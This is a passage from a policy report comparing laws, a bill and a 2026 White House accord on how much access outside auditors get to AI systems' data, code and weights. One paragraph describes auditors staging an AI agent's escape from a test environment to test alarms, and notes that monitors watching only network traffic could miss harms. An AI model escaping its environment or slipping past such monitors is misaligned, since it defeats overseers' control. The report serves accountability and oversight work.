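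California and Virginia have also started to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition reports that California's SB 813 sets up working groups to develop standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These laws will affect who may audit, but none gives auditors any right of access.

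The California Consumer Privacy Act protects secrecy more strongly than any of the laws above. It provides for businesses to give the state's privacy agency assessments of the risks of their use of personal data, but under a clause in the Act, nothing in that section requires them to divulge trade secrets. The applicant tool's maker could report that it trains the tool on past job applications and leave out how it selects and weights them.

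An examiner under the EU rules can overcome a claim of secrecy by showing a need for the information and keeping it confidential. The California clause has no such exception. It also lets the business decide, at least at first, what counts as a trade secret, and the agency can't easily dispute a claim about information it hasn't seen. The clause does little harm if the assessment is only meant to describe risks in general terms, but it would be a poor model for an audit law because a developer could use it to withhold the entire training procedure.

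### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and supply the materials the programme needs on request. These could include the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its training and architecture, which together amount to full pipeline access.

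The examiner would be a government department, which removes some of the usual objections. The department doesn't compete with AI companies, and federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. But the department would hold the most valuable files of several companies at once, making it an attractive target for foreign spies. It is also one of the few examiners that could use all four parts, because its laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and could retrain at least a smaller system to find the cause of a fault.

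The bill would let the department request these materials without first showing that less access had failed. A version with the EU's step-by-step conditions would expose less, because the department could start with queries and documents, then ask for the data or weights when it could explain why it needed them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

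Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord's text, as reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives only the outside auditor's purpose, which is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". It sets no terms for access to data, code, weights or anything else.

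An auditor could do much of this work without seeing any of the four parts. To check whether a company notices when an agent leaves its test environment, the auditor could stage an escape and see whether the alarm goes off and how quickly someone responds. But a control can work as intended and still be too weak. If the alarm monitors only network traffic, the auditor may need to examine the model to find out whether it could cause harm in ways the alarm would miss, and the accord gives the auditor no right to do that.

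The companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaces it on the list. The companies also have until then to form the internal team and publish a plan for technical safety controls, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. Under these deadlines, the auditors will start a month before they have agreed criteria to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

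Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. A company could keep its promise by giving an auditor several months inside the company with employee-level access, as Anthropic did for METR, or by paying a consultant to read its policies for a week.

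The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so without adding terms of access, the Illinois rules would probably still matter, because the amendment lets a developer comply through a federal law instead only if Illinois has designated that law and the law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

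### Whether any instrument grants all four parts

The table shows what an examiner can reach under each instrument.

| Instrument | Examiner | Parts within reach | What the examiner must show first | How it protects secrets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National authority | Training data; procedure and structure through documents, and through source code if needed; queries to the trained model | For source code, that it is necessary and other checks are exhausted or insufficient | Duty of confidentiality | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
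| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Training data; procedure and structure through documents and visits; the trained model as a last resort | For the model, that it has exhausted all other reasonable means and they are insufficient | EU trade secret law applies to access to the model | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office, with outside auditors if it appoints them | As for Article 74, with access to the system on order | For a formal investigation, reasonable grounds for suspicion | Officials may use the information only to enforce the Act | In force |
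| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office, or outside experts acting for the Commission | Structure, weights and source code; training data not mentioned | For compliance checks, that information already gathered is insufficient | Experts must keep secrets and maintain security measures | Since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315, as amended in May 2026 | Auditor hired by the developer | No part named; whatever the audit reasonably needs | That the material is reasonably necessary | Developer can ban copies, restrict notes and redact the report | Audits from 2028 |
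| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | None; published descriptions only | Not applicable | Developer can redact what it publishes | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | State privacy agency | None; the business's own risk assessment | Not applicable | Business need not divulge trade secrets | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | US Department of Energy | All four | That the programme needs the material | General ban on officials disclosing trade secrets | Proposed |
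| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

No instrument in force expressly gives one outside auditor all four parts. The Commission's power over general-purpose models comes closest, since an expert acting for it can get the weights, structure and code, and may be able to get the training data. Once the high-risk duties apply, a notified body could in principle get all four, starting with the data and ending with the weights. It would have to justify its access to the weights, and developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will never have to give a notified body access.

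Auditors hired by developers have much weaker rights. In Illinois they can see what they need to check a company's promises, and under the accord they can see what the company chooses to show them. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit but gives the auditor no right to the tool's code or weights. No instrument in the table gives access to journalists or non-profit groups investigating a system on their own initiative, so they must rely on a customer account and whatever the developer publishes.
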